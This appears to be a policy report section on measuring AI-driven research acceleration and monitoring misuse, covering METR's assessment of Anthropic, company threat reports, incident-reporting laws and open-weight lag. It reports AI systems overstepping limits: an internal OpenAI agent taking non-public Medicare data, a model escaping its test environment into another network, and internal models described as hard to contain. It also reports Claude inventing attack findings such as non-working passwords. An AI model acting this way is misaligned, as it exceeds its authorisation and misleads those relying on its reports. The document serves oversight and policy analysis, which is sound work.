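The public version of the August report said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." The private version, which METR read, was less definite. Its central estimate was slightly below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but the report added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private report implied a speedup of 1.97 times, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

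The public sentence accurately described the central estimate. Anthropic also said in the public report that it had become less confident, because its most concrete tests were becoming too easy to register further gains (Benzinga, 2026). But the public didn't learn how close the estimate was to the threshold of two. If an estimate is 1.97 and the error is equally likely to be in either direction, the true figure has nearly an even chance of being above two. A company that waits for its central estimate to pass two will therefore often react late.

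METR (2026) had found a similar weakness in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's February report. It agreed that the risk was very low, but thought the report's evidence was not enough to show it. A staff survey had too few respondents and crude answer options, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that the argument left out the danger from a large acceleration short of full automation.

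By early November, Anthropic had stated in its stock market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks it already has. METR's assessment supports her on the second condition, since METR ruled out training compute and judged AI to be the main cause. Whether Anthropic meets the first condition is less clear, because METR compared the present with an average rate since March 2024, and Anthropic may have been unusually slow in part of that period. If its fastest sustained rate was higher than the average, progress at twice the average would fall short of the threshold. But AI was already helping somewhat by 2025, so the rate before AI contributed much may have been lower than the average.

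### The alarmed reading

Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. She calls the assessment the most important news about AI risk in a couple of years, because doubling overall progress would require a far larger speed-up for the researchers.

Models improve because of better methods and because of more training compute. Suppose each used to provide half of the growth:

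0.5 from methods + 0.5 from compute = 1.

If total growth doubles to 2 while compute still provides 0.5, methods must provide 1.5, three times as much as before. If methods provided two thirds of the growth to begin with, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty about the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it.

Better methods in turn require both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally:

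progress in methods ∝ √(research labour × experiment compute).

With experiment compute growing as before, a two- to threefold increase in progress takes four to nine times as much labour. She adds that faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the speed-up needed today may be about tenfold. She compares this to each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside. The tenfold estimate is close to the 12-fold figure from Anthropic's staff polls.

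If better models speed up research further and the cycle repeats, naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz also finds the situation grim, but was surprised that others were surprised. He says AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

Someone who finds the tenfold speed-up in Cotra's calculation implausible could conclude that AI is not the main cause of the acceleration, or that the benchmark overstates the acceleration. Anthropic had earlier reported a fourfold gain in staff productivity, and Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called it very unlikely that AI was as useful as having every employee work four times faster at everything, including meetings and thinking.

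The result also depends heavily on the assumption that labour and experiments matter equally. If labour had an exponent of 0.3 instead of 0.5, a 2.5-fold increase in progress would require about 21 times as much labour (2.5^(1/0.3)), which is implausible for a company where AI can't yet do the most important work alone.

Code output provides some independent evidence. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers each merged about eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls this figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. But Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that under standard economic assumptions, coding agents alone must have more than doubled researchers' effective output. His calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.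 A lower limit of two is consistent with Cotra's figure of ten, but also with a much smaller gain.

### Doubts about the benchmark

Other critics question whether the index measures research progress at all. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, which discussed Mythos Preview before METR's assessment, suggested that Anthropic may optimise more heavily for its internal benchmarks, which would inflate its scores compared with Epoch AI's independent tests. METR considered the opposite possibility, that Anthropic tunes its models less than its rivals do. Outside evaluators could test both ideas by giving the models, including unreleased ones, tasks that no developer has seen.

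*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* also raised the possibility that Mythos Preview was simply much larger than its predecessors, in which case progress would slow again once compute returned to its trend. METR's finding on training compute and the scores of later internal models both weaken this explanation.

A harder problem is that the index consists of tasks whose answers can be graded, while much of research is deciding which experiment to run and whether a surprising result matters. Narayanan and Kapoor see the same problem of construct validity in the bar exam. It is less severe here than for claims about lawyers' work, because much of AI research consists of well-specified work such as writing code and making it run faster. METR says the link between its figures and broader real-world ability is uncertain, and Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated. The assessment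 is decent evidence that Anthropic's models are improving faster on gradable tasks, and weaker evidence that the company's research as a whole has doubled in speed.

### Regular metrics for automated research

METR's assessment covered one company once. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 metrics that companies, governments and outside groups could track continuously. They include:

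- how well AI does on research tasks, and trials that compare people with AI;
- surveys of staff, the number of researchers and how they spend their time;
- how a company divides its compute, and the share of research spending that goes to capital;
- the use of AI in high-stakes decisions, lists of what AI agents have permission to do, and incidents in which AI subverts human control.

Besides speed, Chan and colleagues are concerned with the "oversight gap", the difference between how much checking AI-led research needs and how much it gets. Suppose agents produce ten times as many experiments but people can review only twice as many. The share that people review falls by four fifths, even if the agents make no more mistakes than before. A benchmark index would not show this change.

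Anthropic began publishing figures of this kind in September 2026 (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents, and how it allocates compute. The compute figure corresponds directly to a metric that Chan and colleagues propose, and the other two overlap with several more. Anthropic's three measures don't include capital share or researcher headcount.

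These are Anthropic's own figures. The check that Anthropic dropped from METR's assessment would have covered part of its compute allocation, so METR didn't verify it. Anthropic says it plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, give them access similar to that of its internal risk teams, and have them monitor such metrics.

OpenAI and Anthropic have also published their pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026) released Anthropic's curve on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He was responding to a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that companies adopt common limits based partly on loss and not cross each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Loss doesn't depend on which benchmarks a company chooses, but it doesn't reflect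 gains from the later stage of training that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. Kaplan thinks any limit based on loss would need to compensate for several drawbacks.

Chan and colleagues recommend that governments set up confidential reporting for figures too sensitive to publish, and perhaps release only industry-wide totals. This would address Anthropic's stated reason for the redactions, because officials could examine the evidence without passing it on to rivals. The totals would be less useful to the public if one company were far ahead, since they could hide a doubling at that company.

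## Reports of misuse and incidents

Attackers don't give interviews, unlike the Anthropic researchers who talked to METR. Uplift trials use volunteers instead, and usage indices leave out behaviour as rare as an attacker's. Narayanan and Kapoor complained about this gap in the evidence in their first Knight First Amendment Institute essay. Since then, AI companies have described dozens of real cases in enough detail to show what some attackers do. It is still unclear how many attackers use AI and how much less they would achieve without it.

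### Where the reports come from

Most of the detail is in threat reports, which AI companies write about people they have caught misusing their models. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, the company's investigators start from an alert from detection tools, staff or outsiders. They review the user's activity, try to work out who is behind the account, and ban it. The company then chooses which cases to publish. OpenAI has published similar reports for more than two years, and Google publishes them for its Gemini models.

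The AI Incident Database collects news stories that people submit, and its editors group stories about the same event into a single incident. This brings in harms that no company would volunteer, but a rise in the count may mean only that the press is covering AI more.

Some governments now also require developers to report serious incidents, mostly in confidence.

### A spying campaign in 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed that a group was using Claude Code to break into organisations' networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The campaign had about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins. The company spent ten days mapping the campaign, banned accounts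 as it found them, and published the case in November. Anthropic gave no start date, so outsiders can't tell how long the group had been active before anyone noticed.

Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the hands-on work. This figure describes how the group divided the labour, not how much uplift Claude provided. Suppose the group broke into four targets with Claude. If it could have broken into the same four in the same time with hired hackers, Claude saved it some wages but the uplift in break-ins was zero. If it could have broken into only one that way, the uplift was three. The uplift can't be calculated from Claude's logs alone, because they would look the same in both cases.

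Claude also achieved less than it claimed in the logs. It often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting passwords that didn't work, so the attackers had to check its results. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

### One person with 42 targets

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers cases the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. It defines uplift as how much more harm an attacker caused with AI than they would have without it, and looks for it in the speed, scale and depth of an operation. This is similar to the comparison made in a trial, except that a company sees only the harm caused with AI and has to guess how much there would have been without it.

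In the spring of 2026, a single French-speaking hacker attacked European political parties, news outlets and think tanks for political reasons. Anthropic tracked 42 targets and found that the hacker had broken into at least 14. The hacker stole material that included records of party donors and members, and built a website where anyone could look up people connected to a political movement.

The campaign ran for a month on access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, so its traffic was mixed in with the customers' own. The report gives few durations, and this one probably isn't typical, because an attacker using stolen keys is harder to spot.

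Anthropic argues that a year earlier, campaigns like this would have needed many skilled operators. It doesn't know what this person could have done with ordinary tools, and someone who builds custom software may have been quite skilled already. Still, the judgement fits RAND's retest, in which an agent solved challenges that people with chatbots had mostly failed. RAND used passive practice systems, whereas the hacktivist attacked real organisations, some of which presumably had people watching. Each piece of evidence makes up for a weakness in the other, and together they make a fairly strong case that AI agents give lone attackers substantial uplift, though neither quantifies it.

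### Bird flu research on an old model

Anthropic reached a very different conclusion about a researcher who used Claude in work on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Such research can help scientists spot a dangerous natural strain early, but it can also produce knowledge that would help someone create one. The researcher worked from a country where Anthropic doesn't offer its service. By the time the company discovered this in May 2026, the researcher had exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks.

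Claude's safeguards had kept the researcher on two of Anthropic's weakest models, Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judged the uplift "limited", mostly clerical help with data analysis and planning. It based this partly on earlier tests showing that those models can't do expert-level biology. So the companies need capability test results to interpret their own cases, and an error in the tests would carry over into the threat reports.

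The same report describes four more biology cases. In one, the customer of an unauthorised reseller used a newer model, Opus 5, to draft an entire grant application in about an hour. The application concerned the family of viruses that includes smallpox. Using the model surely saved time, but drafting a grant application is very different from building a weapon, and Anthropic does not claim that any of these scientists meant harm. It presents the five cases as evidence that state-linked researchers go to some trouble to use American models, not that Claude is about to make a biological attack possible.

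Defenders could only have learned from real cases that working virologists are customers of a grey-market reseller, and that the operator of one such service regained access within days of a ban. They need to know both facts, and an uplift trial would not have revealed either, though it can measure how well a novice grows cells.

### Nearly nine thousand articles

Heavy use of AI doesn't guarantee much effect. In another of Anthropic's cases, a French advertising agency used Claude to write or rewrite at least 8,913 articles for about 70 fake news websites, but hardly anyone seems to have read them. Anthropic put the operation in Category Two of the Breakout Scale, which has six categories for how far propaganda spreads.

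A Russian operation that OpenAI shut down in 2026 used AI less for its public output and reached further. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* describes how the operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated the operation Category Five, higher than any it had disrupted before. Yet the operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior, and in most cases OpenAI didn't see them use it to create campaign material.

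Much of what the centre published was original research by local employees, according to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026). These employees apparently did not know they were working for Russians.

The Breakout Scale rates the whole operation, including the unwitting staff and the newspapers that picked up its stories. A reader who took Category Five as a rating of ChatGPT's contribution would get the comparison backwards. Some of the evidence is also shaky because people reporting to their boss tend to exaggerate their successes.

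AI companies can't easily check such claims because they see a propaganda campaign mostly while its operators are preparing it. Once the material is published, Anthropic relies on public research and data from other platforms.

### 832 banned accounts

Single cases can't show a trend. To look for one, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026.

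This is much closer to what Narayanan and Kapoor asked for. About two thirds of the account holders had sought help writing malicious software. Only 54 of them, or 6.5%, had used Claude to spread from one machine to another inside a network they had broken into. Most attackers used AI to prepare an attack and not to carry out its later stages, although its use in those stages was growing.

Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, adding points for how threatening the person was, how much the model contributed, and how much harm resulted or could have resulted. The score ranks cases by how worrying they are and isn't the probability that an attack will succeed. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second.

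Guru and colleagues think attackers are moving towards more dangerous uses, but accept that better detection may explain some of the rise. In principle it could explain all of it. Suppose that in each half-year there are 1,000 low-risk attackers and 500 higher-risk ones. In the first half the company catches 20% of each:

100 ÷ (200 + 100) ≈ 33%.

In the second half it still catches 20% of the low-risk attackers, but a new detector lets it catch 50% of the others:

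250 ÷ (200 + 250) ≈ 56%.

One possible explanation is that the attackers haven't changed at all. Anthropic could test this by running its newest detectors over whatever old logs it still has and recounting the cases of misuse.

The 832 accounts were also only some of those Anthropic banned. Guru and colleagues selected the accounts with enough detail to classify, and careless attackers probably leave more detail than careful ones.

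### What the companies don't see and don't tell

The threat reports count cases but don't provide a denominator, such as the number of attackers or attacks, so researchers can't calculate a rate from them alone. If a company describes 20 operations one year and 40 the next, there may be twice as many attackers, or the company may have hired more investigators. The count also depends on tips from outsiders. Anthropic found a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic only after a tip from a group that tracks the Wagner mercenaries.

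One figure in Anthropic's September report is easier to interpret because the company described how it searched. It reviewed 30 days of activity linked to the institutions of hostile states and found roughly 35 biology research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. If it repeated that search every few months with the same rules, the results could be compared over time.

Each company also sees only how its own models are used. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different models at different stages of their work. One service in Anthropic's biology cases automatically sent a more permissive competitor the requests that Claude would refuse. In the same Anthropic report, a Chinese military researcher used both Claude and another model that ran on a private network. Anthropic knows about that model only because the researcher connected it to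 software that Claude had helped to write. Someone who used only an open-weight model would not appear in any company's report.

Then the companies decide what to publish. Anthropic says the cases it publishes are the most notable ones, not typical misuse. In the biology cases it left out the names of institutions, countries and most of the techniques, which seems right, since the details could help an attacker or endanger the scientists. But a company also has commercial reasons to prefer frightening cases, which advertise how capable its model is, to embarrassing ones in which a simple trick defeated the safeguards.

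The conclusions can also suit the company. Anthropic argues from its biology cases that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological abilities is through programmes for trusted users. It may well be right, but Anthropic can adopt this policy as a closed developer and open-weight developers can't, so it would be good for someone else to examine the same evidence.

### The Medicare breach as a test of delay

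On 19 June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It was an internal agent without the usual safeguards, and someone had asked it to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from another Australian agency, it retrieved both public and non-public data from the Medicare site. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patients' records.

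Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament. Its timeline is unusually complete and shows how the time was spent.

| Stage | Dates in 2026 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's internal record of it | 19 June to 12 August | Up to 54 |
| From that record to OpenAI's email to the government | 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 |
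| From the email to the prime minister's office | 10 to 19 September | 9 |

More than half of the 92 days passed before OpenAI recorded the incident, which its security team found by searching through billions of past agent runs. Another month passed before OpenAI told anyone in Australia.

The government also lost time. OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public, and nobody read the email for almost 36 hours. Staff then took until 15 September to confirm the weakness. Australia's AI Safety Institute heard nine days after the email, at the same time as the prime minister's office, though it might have been expected to hear first.

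In this case the delay did little damage. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the incident "completely unacceptable" but said its direct effects were minor, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). That was luck, however, and an agent causing serious harm might have gone undetected for just as long.

The breach also shows how much the reporting of incidents depends on someone searching past activity. *Fortune* reported that by mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most from May or June. It is hard to tell whether the agents behaved worse in those months or OpenAI searched them more thoroughly. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the list, and a company that never searched would have had nothing to publish and would have looked safer.

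Australia now plans a regulator that could penalise AI companies for failing to notify the government "rapidly". A government review also recommended that officials consider compulsory reporting, with fixed deadlines, of misbehaving models and cyber incidents caused by agents (Bot Mutiny, *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes*, 2026). The government accepted all the recommendations but kept the review's findings secret. The new laws could take effect in 2027 (The Straits Times, *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system*, 2026).

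### Who must report, and how fast

California, New York and the European Union have already passed reporting rules for the developers of the most advanced models.

| Law | Who must report | To whom | Deadline | Start date in the law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if lives are at imminent risk | January 2026 |
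| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | The state | 72 hours | January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 |

The EU's voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for reporting incidents without "undue delay". Companies that sign it have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm.

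These deadlines would have shortened only part of the delay in reporting the Medicare breach. If OpenAI discovered the breach on 12 August, a 15-day limit would have required a report by 27 August, two weeks before its email, and a 72-hour limit would have required one 26 days before the email. No limit that starts at discovery could have shortened the 54 days before then, and such a limit gives companies a slight incentive not to look for breaches. A law could address that by also requiring developers to search their agents' records at set intervals.

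SB 53 would probably not have applied anyway. Its definition of a critical safety incident covers deaths and injuries from a stolen or uncontrolled model, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes catastrophe more likely. A catastrophe here means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. An agent that reads a few files on a government server falls well short, and so, as far as anyone knows, do the spying campaign and the hacktivist's break-ins. Anthropic published those cases voluntarily.

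A high threshold for reporting keeps an office from being overwhelmed by reports of every banned account, and small developers from spending their time filling in forms. But it also excludes the lesser cases, which could teach something before a disaster. A sensible compromise might be to require reports of grave incidents within a short deadline and a quarterly summary of the rest in a standard format.

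None of the three laws has yet required anyone to make an incident report public. California's emergency office must produce an anonymised summary each year starting in January 2027, but the individual reports are exempt from public records requests. New York's reporting duty hasn't begun. In the EU, the reports go to regulators, who don't have to publish them. Officials may therefore know more than the public, but researchers still depend on what companies choose to disclose.

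### Matching misuse to attacks

RAND's proposed database of AI misuse and actual cyberattacks would help supply the missing denominator. Aguirre and colleagues direct the recommendation at AI companies and the specialists who investigate attacks, so it doesn't need a new law.

Besides showing which requests led to real damage, such a database could help estimate how much misuse nobody has caught. Biologists face the same problem when they count fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them and put them back, then see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. If the two catches are independent,

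total ≈ first catch × second catch ÷ number in both.

Suppose an AI company identifies 200 criminal operations that used its model. Investigators working from the victims' side independently identify 150 such operations, perhaps from files the attackers left behind, and 30 are on both lists. The estimated total is 200 × 150 ÷ 30 = 1,000, so the company has caught about a fifth of them.

The real lists wouldn't be fully independent, because companies and investigators already exchange tips and both find clumsy attackers more easily. Each of these makes the overlap larger and the estimated total too small, so the estimate would be better read as a minimum. It would cover only the company's own model, although investigators could separately record attacks that seem to have involved an open-weight model.

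The database could also improve estimates of uplift. Investigators could check whether attacks that used AI moved faster or reached more victims than similar attacks that didn't. This would be weaker evidence than a trial, because attackers choose whether to use AI. But the attackers and victims would be real, and even a rough comparison would be better than a company's guess about what a hacktivist could have done without AI.

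All this works for crimes that happen often, such as cyberattacks, where each month's cases can improve the defences against the next month's. A pandemic that someone caused with the help of AI might have no smaller version before it, and the bird flu case is about the closest to a precursor in the public record. For an attack that has never happened, both lists are empty, so the formula can't produce an estimate.

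## Whether such monitoring could warn early enough

A warning of a new kind of attack would have to come from trials, model tests or inside access, and it would have to come in time. It is in time if

detection delay + response time < lead time.

The detection delay is the time between a capability becoming available and a published measurement that shows it. The response time is how long people then need to do something useful, such as adding a safeguard or repairing vulnerable software. The lead time runs from the first measurable sign of the capability to its serious misuse.

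Suppose a model that can break into hospital networks is released in January, and criminals first use it for this in September, giving a lead time of eight months. If testers report in April that it can do this, and hospitals then need six months to repair their systems, the warning comes five months before the attack, but the repairs finish in October, a month after it.

Monitoring can easily warn of slow changes early enough. If firms take ten years to reorganise their work around AI, it hardly matters to policymakers that a survey comes out three months late. Warning of dangerous capabilities in time is harder, partly because "in time" can refer to several deadlines.

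### Three deadlines

A warning might have to come before a company releases a closed model, before someone releases an equally capable open-weight model, or before the first serious misuse.

Luca Righetti noted in his article for METR that trials with human participants rarely fit into the short time between finishing a closed model and releasing it. But a company that finishes a trial after release can still tighten the model's safeguards, so the delay may mean only a few months of extra risk.

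The release of an open-weight equivalent is a stricter deadline, because from then on a warning helps only defenders.

The first serious misuse matters most, but it is hard to date even in hindsight. Anthropic noticed the Claude Code spying campaign in mid-September 2025, the month RAND's trial with chatbots began. If that campaign counts, the trial's results came out eight months too late to warn of it. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a consultancy's report on AI hacking, describes two later incidents. In July 2026 an AI model escaped its test environment and broke into another organisation's network, and by mid-August suspected Chinese attackers had reportedly used autonomous tools against several government bodies in an Asian country. Lambert's *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026) describes a still later turning point, the "Black October" of 2026, when a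 wave of critical software flaws came to light. The lead time for AI cyberattacks therefore varies by about a year, depending on which event counts as the first serious misuse.

The deadlines don't always come in this order. The agent that broke into the Australian Medicare website was an internal one, so a test just before public release could have come too late.

### How long the open-weight gap is

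*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how many days open-weight models took to match closed models' scores. On 3 December 2026, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the best closed models, and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind them.

The gap looks longer in cybersecurity. In July, AISI put it at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. In October, Barry estimated it at six to seven months in Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares the two models on three new simulated networks. Mythos 5 dates from June and Kimi's weights came out in November, so the gap in that comparison was about five months.

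Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of test. Z.ai, the Chinese company behind the open-weight model GLM-5.2, placed its coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, found its overall abilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, which was about six months older. On a software engineering test that CAISI wrote, GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than Opus 4.6. Developers can tune a model to well-known benchmarks more easily than to a test they have never seen, so Raschka's estimate of three months may be too short for skills such as hacking, though a cautious government would still plan for it.

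There is less evidence on biology. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the non-profit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 to be only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the risky tasks that SaferAI set.

An open-weight equivalent of a closed model can also be much cheaper. AISI compared the cost of Opus 4.5 with that of DeepSeek V4-Pro, a comparable open-weight model that came out five months later. On tasks that both models solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. An attacker could make about 45 attempts with the open model for the price of one with the closed model.

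### How late the measurements came

| Measurement | Date of models or data | Publication | Delay | Publicly available by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's usage index | November 2025 | January 2026 | About 2 months | Claude Opus 4.5, which came out after the sample |
| Active Site's biology trial | Mid-2025 | February 2026 | About 6 months | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| RAND's cyber trial | August 2025 | May 2026 | 9 months | Agents that could solve every challenge |
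| RAND's retest, by Sperisen and colleagues | April 2026 | June 2026 | About 2 months | GLM-5.2, an open-weight model close to the one in the retest |
| METR's second developer trial | From August 2025 | February 2026 | Up to 6 months | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| METR's assessment of Anthropic | August to October 2026 | November 2026 | 1 week after the work ended | Some of the models, but not the newest |
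| AISI's Zero Energy test of GPT-6 Astra | By September 2026 | December 2026 | At least 2 months | GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Anthropic's report on the spying campaign | September 2025 | November 2025 | About 2 months | Claude Code, which the attackers had used |
| OpenAI's notice of the Medicare breach | June 2026 | September 2026, to the government | 83 days | Not the agent, which was internal |

RAND's nine-month delay was longer than every current estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind the leading closed models. Even if the trial had found a large uplift and governments had responded the same day, open-weight models would probably already have caught up.

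The retest was much faster but still missed the deadline. According to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026), GLM-5.2 had caused a sensation the weekend before RAND published the retest. That same week, leaders of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI models were only months from dramatically accelerating cyber threats.

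The biology trial found no danger to warn of, but its six-month delay still matters because a reassuring result about last summer's models can mislead people making decisions about this winter's.

### How fast a result goes out of date

Models keep improving while researchers analyse their data. If the length of task that models can complete doubles at a steady rate, then over the delay it grows by a factor of

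growth = 2^(delay ÷ doubling time).

With the 4.7-month doubling time that AISI estimated for cyber tasks, RAND's nine months give

2^(9/4.7) ≈ 3.8.

Nobody has measured a doubling time for laboratory biology, so the nearest substitute is software. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. Over the biology trial's six months, that gives

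2^(6/3.6) ≈ 3.2.

The result depends on the doubling time. Over RAND's nine months, AISI's older estimate of eight months gives a factor of 2.2, while Lyptus Research's 5.7 months, which The Decoder reported, gives 3.0. METR's software trend is fairly stable under different assumptions. When *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people need for each task, the doubling time changed by less than 10%. The horizons themselves are less certain, and could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the people METR timed were unusually fast or slow.

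A 3.8-fold rise in time horizon doesn't mean a 3.8-fold rise in uplift, though. In a biology laboratory, a model with three times the horizon may give a novice no extra help if the obstacle is growing cells by hand. On RAND's harder challenges, by contrast, the success rate rose far more than 3.8-fold between the chatbot trial and the retest.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between two and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Extending an AI system's time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

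METR's tasks may also be tidier than real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, extrapolated METR's trend to September 2026 and got a horizon of 26.7 hours at an 80% success rate. He compared this with figures that OpenAI and Google had published about AI use inside their own companies. OpenAI's figure was about 12 minutes, or 133 times shorter, and Google's was about nine minutes, or 177 times shorter. When Naam matched the models more closely, the gaps fell to factors of 33 and 41.

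Those gaps are still very large, but they don't show that the benchmark is useless for measuring hacking ability. Much of a company's research has no clear right answer, whereas an attacker usually knows at once whether a break-in has worked. METR's November update found a similar divide. Models usually matched or beat skilled people on its coding and optimisation tasks. But when they were asked to design new tests of AI, they produced none that METR's staff judged useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kapoor welcomed the more open-ended tests and said he wasn't surprised that models fell short on them.

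The growth formula is therefore best used to decide when a result is too old to rely on. After a fourfold rise in the time horizon, last year's uplift figure may no longer hold, and only a new trial can provide the new figure.

### What each instrument can see

Delay is only part of the problem, because some instruments would miss a dangerous capability even if researchers published their results overnight.

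| Instrument | Changes it can show | People it covers | Models it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage index | Gradual | Typical users | One company's products |
| Survey | Gradual | Typical workers and firms | Products on the market |
| Uplift trial | None, unless researchers repeat it | Volunteers, usually on average | Models chosen months earlier |
| Model test | Gradual or sudden, if the tasks are hard enough | None, since the model works alone | Public models, and unreleased ones if the company agrees |
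| Inside assessment | Gradual or sudden | One company's researchers | Internal and public models |
| Threat report | New methods, after an attack | Attackers who were caught | One company's models |

AI capabilities can jump suddenly between versions of the same model. AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview before its release, then received a later version. That version was the first model to complete a simulated attack called Cooling Tower, succeeding in three of ten attempts. A government that tested each model only once, at launch, would have missed this jump.

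Trials could reveal more about what the most capable few can achieve. Suppose AI enables one novice in 50 to do something that no novice can do without it. A group of 76 novices has a 78% chance of including at least one such person (1 − 0.98^76). The average success rate would rise by only two percentage points, so the trial would almost certainly find no significant difference. Researchers could decide beforehand to investigate every unexpected success by reading that person's transcripts and giving them a second task. This could provide a warning that the average would not, though it wouldn't measure how common such people are.

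The most serious gap concerns models that the public can't use. *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (Axios, 24 November 2026) reports that both companies hold models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. According to the article, many employees no longer believe that the strongest models can be safely released, though some insiders think the problem can be fixed.

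Access to internal models could let outsiders start testing much earlier. Suppose a company has a model for three months before releasing it, and an open-weight equivalent appears five months after the release. If testing takes two months and the response takes another four, starting when the company first has the model would complete the response two months before the open-weight equivalent appears, while starting at the public release would complete it a month too late.

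Outsiders would also have to be free to publish what they find. Naam calls Anthropic's redactions of METR's assessment "irresponsible" for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress soon. He thinks OpenAI has set a better standard by publishing data on its internal use of AI. But a public warning doesn't need every detail, and a government could act on a confidential one.

Early access wouldn't remove the danger from internal models. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. If such a model can act against its developer, the lead time may end before outsiders know the model exists.

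### Faster trials and cheaper tests

If the six-monthly trials that Righetti proposes each took six months to publish, the newest result would always be between six and 12 months old. At METR's doubling time, the time horizon would have grown between 3.2 and 10 times since the researchers chose which models to test. Cutting the publication delay to two months would reduce that to between 1.5 and 4.7 times, so faster publication would help a good deal even without more trials.

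He suggests a continuous trial for periods when governments need constant evidence. It would recruit new participants all the time and give them each new model as it comes out. Such a trial would have little statistical power. If researchers recruited 150 people every six months and switched models every two months, they would test each model with about 25 people using AI and 25 without it. According to the formula from the biology trial, groups of that size could reliably detect a rise in the success rate from 5% to about 37%, but nothing much smaller. Researchers could improve on this by reusing earlier control groups, provided that the internet without AI hasn't changed much, but the trial would still be poor at detecting a doubling of the success rate.

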